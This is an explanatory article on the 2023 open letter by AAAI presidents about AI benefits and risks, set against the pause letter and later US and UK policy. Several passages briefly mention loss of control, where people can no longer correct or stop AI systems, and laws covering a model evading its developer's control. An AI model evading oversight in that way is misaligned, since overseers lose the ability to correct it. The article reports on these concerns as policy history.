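# The AAAI presidents' 2023 open letter "Working Together on Our Future with AI"

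## Who wrote the letter, and when

*Working Together on Our Future with AI* is an open letter on the benefits and risks of artificial intelligence. Nineteen current, past or incoming presidents of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, signed it in spring 2023. It came out between two better-known appeals. In March the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI models. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement about the risk of human extinction from AI.

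AAAI was founded in 1979. By the time of *A 20-Year Community Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Research in the US* (2019), it had over 4,000 members and more than 200 elected fellows. Its stated purpose is to study thought and intelligent behaviour scientifically, and how to build them into machines. It also aims to improve public understanding of AI and to advise the people who plan and fund research. Two of the 2023 signatories, Yolanda Gil and Bart Selman, led the roadmap after a US computing research body asked AAAI's leadership to take it on. Since 1985, AAAI presidents have typically spent six years in its leadership, with two years each as president-elect, president and past president.

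### The order of events

OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The pause letter, in full *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, is dated 22 March and uses GPT-4 as its threshold. Perrigo (2023) reported on it for TIME on 29 March in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*. On 12 April the Future of Life Institute followed the letter with a paper of policy recommendations. The AAAI letter dates from these same weeks. The CAIS statement, in full *Statement on AI Risk*, came on 30 May, the date on the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023).

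The exact day of the AAAI letter is harder to establish. Neither the text on AAAI's website nor the listing among its news items has a date. The signatories don't mention GPT-4 or the pause letter, so the wording doesn't settle it either. Pyle, in *‘The Godfather of A.I.’ Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead*, a short article for a trade outlet, put it in March, which would mean it appeared only a few days after the pause letter reached the newspapers.

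There is some weak evidence that the letter was not published in March. On 6 April CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, ran an overview of the debate under a heading about two public letters. One was the pause letter, and the other was a reply from the DAIR Institute, an AI research group whose members accused the Future of Life Institute of "fearmongering and AI hype" and wanted attention on the harms of existing systems. CSET would probably have included a letter from nineteen presidents of a scientific society if it had known about it, though an editor could easily have missed one that was a day or a week old. The letter was certainly public by early May, because journalists mentioned it when they covered Geoffrey Hinton's departure from Google. That leaves a window of about five weeks, and early April is a reasonable guess.

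The letter does not name a drafter. The names are listed by office, so their order does not show who wrote it. Francesca Rossi, the sitting president, comes first, then Stephen Smith, the president-elect, then the others by term of office, latest first. AAAI published two versions of the opening paragraph, so someone revised the text. In the news item, the aim is for society "to reap the great promise of AI while managing its risks"; in the full letter, it is for society to "shape the future of AI" while doing so. The full letter puts more weight on steering the technology and less on its benefits. It is unclear which version came first.

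### The signatories

The letter gives each signatory's term and, in most cases, an employer.

| Signatory | Term as AAAI president | Employer given in the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Francesca Rossi | 2022–2024 | IBM |
| Stephen Smith | 2024–2026 (president-elect) | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bart Selman | 2020–2022 | Cornell University |
| Yolanda Gil | 2018–2020 | University of Southern California |
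| Subbarao Kambhampati | 2016–2018 | Arizona State University |
| Thomas Dietterich | 2014–2016 | Oregon State University |
| Manuela Veloso | 2012–2014 | JPMorgan Chase (AI Research) |
| Henry Kautz | 2010–2012 | University of Rochester |
| Martha Pollack | 2009–2010 | none given |
| Eric Horvitz | 2007–2009 | Microsoft |
| Alan Mackworth | 2005–2007 | University of British Columbia |
| Ron Brachman | 2003–2005 | Cornell University |
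| Tom Mitchell | 2001–2003 | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Bruce Buchanan | 1999–2001 | University of Pittsburgh |
| Randall Davis | 1995–1997 | MIT |
| Barbara Grosz | 1993–1995 | Harvard University |
| Patrick Hayes | 1991–1993 | none given |
| Raj Reddy | 1987–1989 | Carnegie Mellon University |
| Ed Feigenbaum | 1980–1981 | Stanford University |

Fourteen of the nineteen signatories gave a university as their employer, and all of those universities except British Columbia are in the United States. Three worked for companies, including Horvitz at Microsoft. His position was the most delicate, because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and was already building OpenAI's models into its products. None of the nineteen ran a laboratory whose main business was training frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day.

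The table gives the terms the signatories expected in 2023, but Rossi served an extra year, until 2025, according to AAAI's list of past officers. Smith has since succeeded her, and AAAI's page of current officers lists Rossi as past president and Michael Wooldridge of Oxford as president-elect.

The same list of past officers makes it possible to check who is missing. It has twenty-six presidents from 1979 through Rossi, and eighteen of them signed; Smith, who had not yet taken office, makes nineteen. The eight who did not sign had all died:

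- Allen Newell (president 1979–1980), in 1992
- Woodrow Bledsoe (1984–1985), in 1995
- John McCarthy (1983–1984), in 2011
- David Waltz (1997–1999), in 2012
- Marvin Minsky (1981–1982), in 2016
- Daniel Bobrow (1989–1991), in 2017
- Nils Nilsson (1982–1983), in 2019
- Patrick Winston (1985–1987), in 2019

Every living president of AAAI signed the letter. This is unusual for an open letter, since most petitions show who agreed but not how many others read the text and declined. The text is probably cautious as a result, because any one of the nineteen could have left the list incomplete by refusing. As a sample of AI researchers in 2023, the group leans heavily towards senior American academics, several of whom led the society decades before large language models existed.

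### Whose views the letter states

The nineteen signed as individuals. They described themselves as people "who have served in leadership positions" in AAAI, and a note at the end attributes the views to the signatories, which "do not necessarily reflect those of their institutions". Those institutions clearly include IBM, Microsoft, JPMorgan and the universities. It is less clear whether they include AAAI, but the letter's wording suggests that the society did not write it, since the signatories encourage "the AAAI and its members" to expand their work on safety, ethics and the effects of AI on society, and AAAI would be unlikely to address itself that way.

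AAAI's governing body, the Executive Council, had about a dozen councillors besides the officers in early 2023. A new president-elect and new councillors had taken office at its July 2022 meeting. Three of the signatories held office when the letter came out: Rossi as president, Smith as president-elect and Selman as past president. Neither the secretary-treasurer, David E. Smith, nor any of the councillors signed.

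There is no sign that the council or the membership adopted the text. Neither the letter nor AAAI's pages about its officers and panels mention a vote. AAAI showed some goodwill by carrying the letter on its website and in its news, but the site's menu doesn't list it, though it does list the society's presidential panels and two policy reports from 1994 and 1995. The presidents wrote as individuals, with the authority of offices that most of them had already left, so "the AAAI letter" is only a convenient short name.

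### Earlier work on long-term risk

Some of the signatories had been discussing the long-term effects of AI since well before GPT-4. In 2008 Horvitz, then AAAI president, commissioned a study that became the Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures, which he and Selman cochaired. According to AAAI, the panel was to consider when and how AI might succeed, including the prospect of machines that reach or surpass human abilities, and what society could do in advance. It was also to consider concerns about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop AI systems. In describing the panel's remit, AAAI cited the statistician I. J. Good, who had proposed that clever enough machines could bring about an "intelligence explosion", and the novelist Vernor Vinge, who wrote of a coming "singularity".

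The panel had twenty-five members and three focus groups, which covered the pace and control of AI, potentially disruptive advances, and ethical and legal challenges. Many of the members met at Asilomar in California on 21 and 22 February 2009. Seven panel members later signed the AAAI letter: Horvitz, Selman, Dietterich, Grosz, Mackworth, Mitchell and Veloso. Waltz, one of the eight AAAI presidents who died before 2023, chaired the group on ethics and law.

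Another open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, began circulating six years later, in January 2015. Its signatories wanted more research on making AI systems robust and beneficial, and said that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They named the AAAI panel as one of the projects that such considerations had already prompted. AAAI's journal, *AI Magazine*, reprinted the letter in its winter issue, when nearly 7,000 people had signed.

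The reprint of *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* lists the earliest signatories in the order they signed. Stuart Russell, coauthor of the standard AI textbook, is first, followed by Dietterich (then AAAI's president), Horvitz, Selman and Rossi. Mitchell, Kautz and Mackworth appear further down, along with Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Geoffrey Hinton. At least seven of the nineteen had signed this letter from the institute that would later publish the pause letter. At least nine had taken part in the panel, the 2015 letter or both.

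Given this history, it is implausible that the AAAI letter's signatories had never thought much about the more extreme concerns about AI, or that they wanted nothing to do with the people who raised them. The history doesn't show what they had concluded. The panel's task was to consider a list of questions, and the 2015 letter recommended only research, so a person could sign it while thinking catastrophe very unlikely.

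### How the press described it

The AAAI letter got far less attention than the pause letter. Reporters who mentioned it usually gave it one sentence, as background to the news that Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had left Google in early May 2023 and begun to speak publicly about the dangers of AI. Two of these articles give rather different impressions of the letter.

Pyle wrote that in March AAAI "also warned of the risks of AI", and that nineteen current and former leaders "released their own letter". The sentence reads as if the society issued a warning and its leaders then wrote a separate letter. It also makes the letter sound like a companion to the pause letter, which Pyle had described just before. Brown, in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, an article for the MIT Sloan School of Management, instead described the letter as "calling for collaboration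 to address the promise and risks of AI".

Brown's version is much closer to the text. The signatories said their purpose was "to provide a balanced perspective on managing the progress in the field". They set out the benefits of AI before its risks, then asked for wide cooperation. Describing the letter only as a warning leaves out their enthusiasm, which takes up at least as much space as their concern.

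Pyle also noted that Hinton had signed neither letter. Hinton chose not to sign the pause letter, which was open to anyone, but his absence from the AAAI letter means very little. Only AAAI presidents signed it, and Hinton served on AAAI's council until 1991 but was never its president.

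## What the letter says and asks for

The letter has five paragraphs and just under 600 words. The last two paragraphs consist mostly of requests.

### Benefits and risks

The signatories start with uses of AI that most people never notice: navigation, cancer screening and mail sorting. They then turn to newer results and, in the text that AAAI published, credit AI with revealing the structure of "hundreds of thousands of proteins" in two years. This was an understatement, since DeepMind's AlphaFold had predicted the structures of more than 200 million by the summer of 2022. They also mention hospital care, detailed weather prediction, new materials and ideas for engineers, and they expect AI to be "increasingly game-changing" in healthcare, climate, education and engineering.

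This list doesn't include chatbots, although ChatGPT, released a few months earlier, was the main reason the public was arguing about AI. Most of the examples are systems that do one narrow job, so a reader could accept all of them and still be just as worried about GPT-4.

The letter lists the risks of AI in one sentence. AI systems might make errors, give biased recommendations, threaten privacy, "empower bad actors with new tools" and "have an impact on jobs". The wording is mild, and the impact on jobs could be good or bad. The risk from bad actors is the broadest of the five, because the new tools could be anything from better phishing emails to help with a biological weapon. The signatories introduce the list with "including", so they did not present it as complete, but none of the five risks is that a system might act against the wishes of the people in charge of it.

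The signatories call their perspective "balanced" without defining the word. They don't estimate how large or how likely any benefit or risk is, so the balance is only in the presentation, which gives benefits and risks a paragraph each of about the same length. But only the first sentence of the risk paragraph describes risks, and the other four are about remedies. The signatories write that researchers are "hard at work" on "these shortcomings and risks", which they treat as problems that research, engineering and policy can reduce.

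Their first remedy is AI itself, which developers can use "to create trusted oversight and guardrails". For example, a second model might check the first one's answers and block harmful ones before the user sees them. They also name cryptography and human-computer interaction design, which aims to make machines easy to use well. They give no examples, but cryptographic methods can let hospitals train a model together without sharing patient records, and a good interface can show a doctor how uncertain a diagnosis is. Outside technology, they see room for standards, laws and regulations.

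The list is sensible, but the signatories offer no evidence of how well any of these remedies work, and the remedies fit some risks much better than others. Errors and privacy have fairly obvious technical remedies, but the effects on jobs do not, and the signatories suggest no policy for them, such as retraining. They also don't address how to establish that an AI used to oversee other AI is trustworthy, when it may have the same faults as the system it checks.

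### Requests to each group

| Addressee | What the signatories ask for |
|---|---|
| Civil society organisations | Give their views on how AI influences society and what people want from it |
| Governments | Make sure scientists have enough resources for research on large-scale models; support research that joins technical and social questions; encourage good risk assessment; "insightfully regulate applications"; stop criminal uses |
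| Technology companies | Help to develop ways of giving university researchers access to models, resources and expertise; be open about the technologies they develop; share information about their work on safety, reliability, fairness and equity |
| AI researchers, and AAAI in particular | Expand their work on safety, reliability, ethics and effects on society; reward strong work on these subjects; add tracks on ethics and responsibility to the main conferences |

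Some of these requests are much firmer than others. The signatories say plainly that companies should be transparent, but on access they ask companies only to "engage in developing means for providing" it, which a company could do by joining a committee. The requests to AAAI are the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether a conference has an ethics track. The request to regulate applications (the uses of AI in, say, medicine or lending) touches on a dispute over whether governments should regulate the models themselves, but the word "insightfully" is too vague to guide a regulator.

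Money for research on large models and access to company systems would both have helped universities, where most of the signatories worked. The requests therefore served the signatories' own interests, though that doesn't make them wrong. Outside researchers can hardly check companies' claims about their models without building comparable ones or examining the originals.

The letter contains no deadlines, sums of money or threshold above which a model would need extra scrutiny, and it proposes no penalty for a company that ignores it. It never mentions extinction or loss of control. The closest it comes is a phrase in the last paragraph, "longer-term effects of AI on people and society", which describes what existing conferences and workshops already study.

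Most of the letter's requests are so general that they are easy to agree with and hard to test. The three on computing for researchers, access to company models and disclosure by companies are specific enough to compare with what had happened by late 2026.

### Public computing for researchers

The AAAI signatories asked for "sufficient" resources without mentioning that the United States already had a plan to provide them. On 24 January 2023, a federal task force published its final report on a National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared infrastructure that would give researchers and students the computing power and data they lacked. Cutting-edge work was often out of reach for people outside well-resourced companies and institutions, according to the White House's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource Task Force Releases Final Report* (2023). The task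 force asked Congress for $2.6 billion over six years, according to Stanford HAI's *New Report Details Costs and Structure of a National AI Research Resource* (2023). That figure is the best available guide to what would have been sufficient.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the US agency that funds much of the country's university research, launched a pilot in January 2024. The launch followed an executive order from President Biden, according to ASME's *Senate Reintroduces Bipartisan CREATE AI Act to Codify National AI Research Resource*. Bruch (2026) reported for the San Diego Supercomputer Center, in *Strengthening America’s AI Ecosystem*, that the pilot connected about 900 research teams and educators with AI resources in its first two and a half years. NSF counts more than 25 private-sector partners.

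In September 2026 NSF announced $35 million over five years for a permanent operations centre in San Diego. The money will fund a national portal, training, user support and coordination. Federal, academic and private providers supply the computing, so the award is not directly comparable with the $2.6 billion estimated for the whole resource. The number of teams is also weak evidence of whether the signatories' request was met. They wanted scientists to be able to do research on large-scale models, and a team can benefit from NAIRR without working with one.

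As of mid-2026, the NAIRR programme had no statute establishing it, so a later administration could close it fairly easily. Senators from both parties reintroduced a bill to establish it by statute, the CREATE AI Act, in April 2026, and the House version had passed in committee by June, according to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026).

The letter also asks governments to support research on AI's wider influences, but NSF has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 it began cancelling grants that the Department of Government Efficiency considered too focused on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some funded work on detecting deepfakes, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (2026).

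The signatories addressed governments in general, and Britain has made a larger commitment than the San Diego award. *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) describes a £250 million first stage, focused on supercomputers in Cambridge and Bristol, and a later pledge of more than £1 billion to expand the programme. The government aims to reach twenty times the 2025 capacity by 2030. California has done much less. Its law SB 53 (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) provides for a consortium to plan a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but even the planning depends on the legislature funding it.

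### Academic access to company models

Progress here is harder to measure, partly because "access" can mean several things. A professor can pay to use a commercial chatbot, but the signatories evidently wanted more, since they asked for "resources, and expertise" as well as models. Some safety research requires looking inside a model or studying versions that the company has not released.

NAIRR has helped to some extent. The pilot linked researchers with companies including OpenAI, Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, as Government Executive noted, and the operations centre is to offer AI models alongside computing and data. These arrangements come close to the means of access the signatories described, which companies would help to develop. But such a partnership may give researchers only credits for using a finished product, and participation is voluntary.

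SB 53 doesn't fill the gap, because it doesn't require the largest developers to give any university researcher access. They have to describe their approach to using outside assessors and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in testing a new model, but a developer could truthfully report that outsiders had little involvement. The law's definition of deployment does make early access a little easier. It excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so doing that does not trigger the reports that a release would.

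New York's counterpart, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, exempts accredited universities engaged in academic research. The exemption frees them from a developer's duties but doesn't give them a right to study anyone else's models. The state may do more through a research centre that Governor Kathy Hochul announced in November 2026. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) reports that the centre will test frontier models independently and train safety experts. It could give some outside scientists closer access to company systems, though this would be narrower than the general access for universities that the signatories had in mind.

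### Disclosure by companies

Governments have gone furthest beyond the letter on disclosure. California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. DLA Piper, in *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025), expected it to be the country's broadest public transparency law for AI developers.

SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and it imposes its strictest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours to alert an authority if someone's life is in imminent danger.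 The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is now very similar to California's law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* compares the two in detail. New York allows only 72 hours for reporting an incident and permits penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations, down from $30 million in the original version. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement every two years. Unlike California's law, New York's act does not protect employees who report dangers. On 17 November 2026, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

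The two laws have the thresholds, deadlines and penalties that the letter lacks, but they address rather different concerns. Of the letter's five risks, they deal directly only with bad actors. Both define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading the control of its developer or user. California's legislators named "loss of control" in their findings. Neither law requires companies to publish anything about fairness or equity, which the AAAI signatories had specifically requested.

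Much of the information will also stay out of public view. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details from what they publish, provided they describe and justify the redactions. Incident reports go to state officials and are exempt from public disclosure, though anonymised summaries will follow each year. The signatories asked companies to "share information" but did not say with whom, so it is hard to judge whether this limited disclosure would have satisfied them.

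There is no sign that the AAAI letter influenced either law. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) traces the California law to SB 1047, a bill Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, and to the expert working group he convened afterwards.

SB 53 contains some evidence of what a request can achieve without enforcement. The legislators acknowledged in their findings that the major developers had already voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks, much as the AAAI presidents had hoped companies would. But they concluded that some developers' reporting was still too inconsistent and incomplete to protect the public, so they made reporting compulsory.

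## Why the letter does not call for a pause

The AAAI letter does not mention a pause in AI development, so it neither endorses nor rejects one. It also gives no view on how fast companies should train new models. The signatories write about "managing the progress in the field", which assumes that progress will continue, but someone who wanted a six-month halt could have written the same words. Any account of their position therefore has to rest on what they asked for instead, and on what individual presidents said or signed elsewhere.

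### The case for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) starts from a failure of planning. It describes AI labs as being in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that nobody, including their makers, can "understand, predict, or reliably control". It asks all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months, in a public and verifiable pause that includes "all key actors". If the labs do not act quickly, it says, governments should impose a moratorium.

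"Pause Giant AI Experiments" proposed that labs and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety protocols, and that outside auditors check that labs followed them. Systems that met the protocols should be safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". In 2023 nobody knew how to show that a large language model met such a high standard. The letter also called for changes that would outlast the pause, including regulators dedicated to AI, liability for harm, public money for safety research, and tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power.

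The proposal was narrower than its critics sometimes assumed. In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio wrote that he had signed a letter about governing systems larger than GPT-4, "not AI at large". Stuart Russell similarly argued, in remarks reported by Sharma (2025) for the World Economic Forum, that developers should hold back more powerful models until regulation could catch up, because governments move slowly and the technology was moving fast.

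Much of this is compatible with what the AAAI presidents asked for. They wanted governments to fund academic research on large-scale models. A pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4 would hardly have affected that research, because universities could not afford to train such models.

The Future of Life Institute answered its critics on 31 March in *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Some had objected that "more powerful than GPT-4" had no clear meaning, and the institute proposed using the total computation that goes into training a model as the measure. Others feared that other countries would catch up, and the staff replied that six months was too short for that. The staff also suspected that the leading labs would like a pause but felt unable to stop while their competitors carried on. If so, a joint commitment could give the labs a pause that none of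 them could get alone.

Supporters of a pause cited the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms) as a precedent. Biologists had halted some experiments because of possible hazards, and at the conference they agreed on rules for resuming them. The example shows that scientists can stop and then continue more safely. But the biologists were restraining their own research, while an AI pause would have had to bind companies competing for customers.

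Other critics thought the letter distracted from harms AI was already causing. The institute listed some of these harms, including discrimination, misinformation and damage to workers, and denied that anyone had to choose between present and future problems.

### Horvitz's argument for more research

Eric Horvitz, one of the nineteen AAAI signatories, opposed the pause in a Fortune interview published on 30 April, *Microsoft’s chief scientific officer, one of the world’s leading A.I. experts* (Mathews, 2023). He called it "a very ill-defined request in some ways", was not sure it was feasible, and thought six months was too short to mean much. He instead wanted "an acceleration of research and development", along with more investment in guiding and regulating the technology.

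Horvitz had discussed the question at the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. He wanted to know which specific activities a pause should stop, and whether stopping them would do more good than studying the problems and looking for solutions.

He argued partly that developers learn about a system by letting people use it. Before Microsoft released its Bing chatbot widely, some early users talked to it for hours to see if it would go wrong, pushing it in ways that the company's own testers had not. This is a good argument for limited trials but a weak one against the pause letter, because the institute had asked labs to stop training larger models and had said explicitly that systems already on the market could stay in use.

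Horvitz also doubted that telling companies to stop would control the technology, because others would copy it. Soon after OpenAI released its image generator DALL-E 2, two or three open-source versions appeared, some of them better in certain ways. This objection is stronger for image generators than for language models more powerful than GPT-4, which very few organisations had the money or chips to train in 2023.

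Horvitz was Microsoft's chief scientific officer, so his employer had a stake in whether AI development paused. He also advised President Biden as a member of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Microsoft's interest is a reason to examine his arguments carefully, but the arguments don't depend on that interest, and people with no connection to the company made some of the same ones.

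Horvitz respected the people who had signed the pause letter, found their concern reasonable, and agreed that nobody yet understood everything that happens inside these models. To support its claim that AI was becoming "human-competitive at general tasks", the pause letter cited a paper he had written with colleagues at Microsoft about "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4. He therefore largely agreed with the letter about what the model could do, but disagreed about what should follow.

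Horvitz's proposals were close to those in the AAAI letter. He favoured more research, and he wanted companies to share their models with academics, as Microsoft was already doing with some of its largest. He thought the government should regulate particular uses of AI. His interview is therefore a good guide to why someone might sign the AAAI letter and reject a pause. It doesn't represent the views of all nineteen signatories, because at least one of the others, and very probably two, had signed the pause letter.

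### Presidents who signed the pause letter

Bart Selman signed both the AAAI letter and the pause letter. As of 5 May 2023, the Future of Life Institute listed him third among the pause letter's most prominent signatories, after Bengio and Russell and just ahead of Elon Musk, and described him as "past president of AAAI".

Alan Mackworth very probably signed as well. Career Settler's *List of Signatories in the Letter* (2023), a blog's copy of an early version with about 1,340 names, lists him at number 79. The evidence for him is slightly weaker than for Selman, because pranksters added some false names after the letter leaked early. But the institute said it had since improved its checks and that the names at the top were genuine.

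The other seventeen presidents appear neither in that early copy nor in the May selection of prominent signatories. This is only weak evidence that they didn't sign. Selman isn't in the early copy either, so at least one president's name was added later, and the total eventually reached 31,810. A missing name also doesn't mean the person refused, since they might not have been invited or might have disliked open letters in general.

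The AAAI letter most likely doesn't mention a pause because the presidents disagreed about it. Horvitz would not have signed a text that mentioned a pause favourably, and Selman would hardly have signed one that opposed it, so the letter is unlikely to have been meant as a joint rejection of the pause. There is no public record of the drafting to confirm this. The presidents may instead have written most of the text before the pause letter came out and seen no need to change it.

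### What signing meant to early signatories

Some people who signed the pause letter may not have wanted exactly what it requested. The institute's staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several nonprofits. The other signatories first learned of it when they were asked to sign, and could only accept or decline the whole text.

In *Why They're Worried* (2023), MIT students Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec asked some of the earliest signatories why they had signed. They emailed the first hundred signatories whose addresses they could find, along with nearly all the early ones connected to MIT. They sent 143 emails and received 37 contributions through interviews and written questionnaires, speaking personally with 21 people. The participants lived on five continents and included retired academics, active researchers, law professors and company executives. They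 approved the way the students presented their views.

Almost none of these signatories of the pause letter had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and several did not think it was the right request. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". One anonymous signatory had not read the whole letter. Most did not expect the apocalyptic outcomes that parts of the letter describe, and many worried more about misinformation, fraud, lost jobs and the concentration of power in a few companies.

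The signatories mainly wanted to get attention. Some hoped to reach regulators. Alan Winfield, a professor of robot ethics, said, "A thousand signatures won't make a difference. Regulators will." Others wanted the public to take the risks more seriously. Peter Reiner, a neuroethicist, thought the letter gave companies "some cover" for being cautious, because a firm that slowed down could point to a thousand experts who had asked it to.

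A few people wanted to go further than the letter. James Koppel, a software researcher, opposed building anything more powerful than GPT-4 if there was even a 1% chance that it would wipe out humanity.

The sample is small, and only about a quarter of the people contacted took part. People with unusual reasons may have been especially keen to explain them. Neither Selman nor Mackworth is among the participants the students thank by name, so the two men's motives may have differed from those in the sample. Selman had worked on long-term risks for over a decade and may well have wanted the pause itself.

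Still, the interviews help explain how someone could sign both letters. A researcher who wanted regulation, more safety work and public attention could find something to support in each. The clearest difference is about speed. Every signatory interviewed thought AI development was moving too fast, and the AAAI letter contains no such complaint.

### Defining and verifying a pause

Horvitz's criticism that the request was ill-defined was initially fair, since the pause letter gives no measure of a model's power. The institute's proposal to measure power by the computation used in training partly answered the objection. Developers can calculate that amount before training starts, and California later used a computation threshold in SB 53.

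In spring 2023, however, OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so other labs could only estimate where the limit lay. Computation is also an imperfect guide to ability. Developers keep finding ways to get better results from the same amount, and they can improve a finished model by training it further or connecting it to other software. A lab could therefore have respected the limit and still produced a more capable system than GPT-4.

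A harder problem was that the drafters wanted a verifiable pause but did not explain how anyone would verify it. Tracking large pools of computing power would have helped, but governments had no system for doing so, and building one was among the drafters' goals. At first, the world would have had to rely largely on the companies' word. That might have been tolerable for a short time, because few companies could train such models and a secret project would have needed many people to keep quiet, but it would have been a poor basis for a long moratorium.

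### What six months could achieve

The institute conceded that its governance proposals would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". Its staff hoped that the pause would create the political will to carry them out. They also defended the pause by arguing that it was too short for foreign competitors to catch up. A longer pause would give more time for safety work but weaken this argument.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time. If that was accurate, a six-month pause might have done little to disrupt the leading lab or delay its next large model.

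The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thought that people who expected advanced AI to be catastrophic had the most coherent reason to support a pause. In their view, as he summarised it in *If AI scaling is to be shut down*, six months was "very far from sufficient" but better than nothing, and scaling would be safe only once people understood their AIs deeply. He was "deeply confused" by some of the others who had signed the pause letter. Struckman and Kupiec's interviews offer an explanation, since many of their participants used the letter as an alarm and cared little about the exact length of the pause.

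The call for a six-month pause worked well enough as a warning. The institute reported that UNESCO had already used the pause letter to urge its member states to move faster on AI ethics. But when people sign a policy proposal for the attention it brings, it is harder for governments to tell how much support the policy has.

### Regulating applications or models

The AAAI presidents asked governments to regulate applications of AI. American agencies already police discrimination in hiring and housing and oversee the safety of cars, and Horvitz thought it "healthiest" for them to treat AI as another form of automation in the fields they know. An employer who uses a biased system to reject applicants does the same harm whether the model is large or small, so limiting computation would be the wrong way to prevent it.

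The pause letter calls for oversight of the models themselves. The best argument for this is that one general-purpose model can have thousands of uses, including criminal ones that no agency licenses. If a model can help someone build a weapon, it makes more sense to test it before release than to wait for an application to regulate. Some dangers could also arise before any application exists, for example if someone steals a model or it behaves unexpectedly during testing.

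The two approaches can work together, and a government that wants to deal with biased hiring and dangerous capabilities probably needs both. Since 2023, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act have put duties directly on the developers of the largest models. This is closer to the pause letter's approach than to Horvitz's, but neither law requires developers to stop training.

### Later calls to stop or slow down

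The labs did not pause. By September 2023, companies and consumers had "only accelerated their adoption of the technology" (Albergotti, 2023, *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*). OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025.

In March 2025, AAAI published a report on the future of AI research by a panel that Francesca Rossi had led as president. The panel's survey of the research community received 475 responses. About 70% of those who answered the relevant question opposed halting research aimed at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, until there is a way to fully control it. This is the best evidence of how AI researchers around the society felt about stopping, but it doesn't show that they would have opposed the 2023 pause. A halt until scientists achieve full control could last for decades, so someone could easily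 reject it and still accept a six-month pause. The result also doesn't show how Rossi or any other president would have answered.

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute released its *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for an open-ended prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* reported early support from more than 1,000 experts and public figures, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatories.

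The Center for AI Safety noted that the pause letter had proposed a specific policy on a clear timetable, whereas the new statement combined a broad coalition with a call for action. The new statement avoids the objection that six months is too short but makes Horvitz's question about definitions more pressing. Developers can measure computation, but there is no agreed test for when a research project becomes an attempt to build superintelligence or when scientists have reached a consensus.

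UBC Computer Science's *Can Canada constrain AI?* (2026) introduces an interview with Mackworth about the challenges of regulating AI and whether age-based bans make sense. These questions concern rules for existing products, so his interest in them doesn't show whether he supports or opposes a pause.

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. This request was more cautious than the 2023 call for a pause, because the employees wanted to make a slowdown possible before anyone had to decide on it. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts favoured an agreement like those on nuclear arms, with verification and limits on every side, to meet the objection that a pause would give China an advantage. Verification,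 the weakest part of the pause letter, was by 2026 the main thing that supporters of a slowdown wanted to build.

The US government had meanwhile shown that it could hold back particular models. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, according to Fortune, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These interventions weaken the claim that no one can make a leading company stop. But they restricted access to finished models, which is much easier to observe than training, and the government acted under few published rules.

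## How the letter differs from the statement on extinction

The CAIS statement is a single 22-word sentence. Its signatories hold that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They don't say how likely extinction is or how it might happen, and they don't ask anyone in particular to act.

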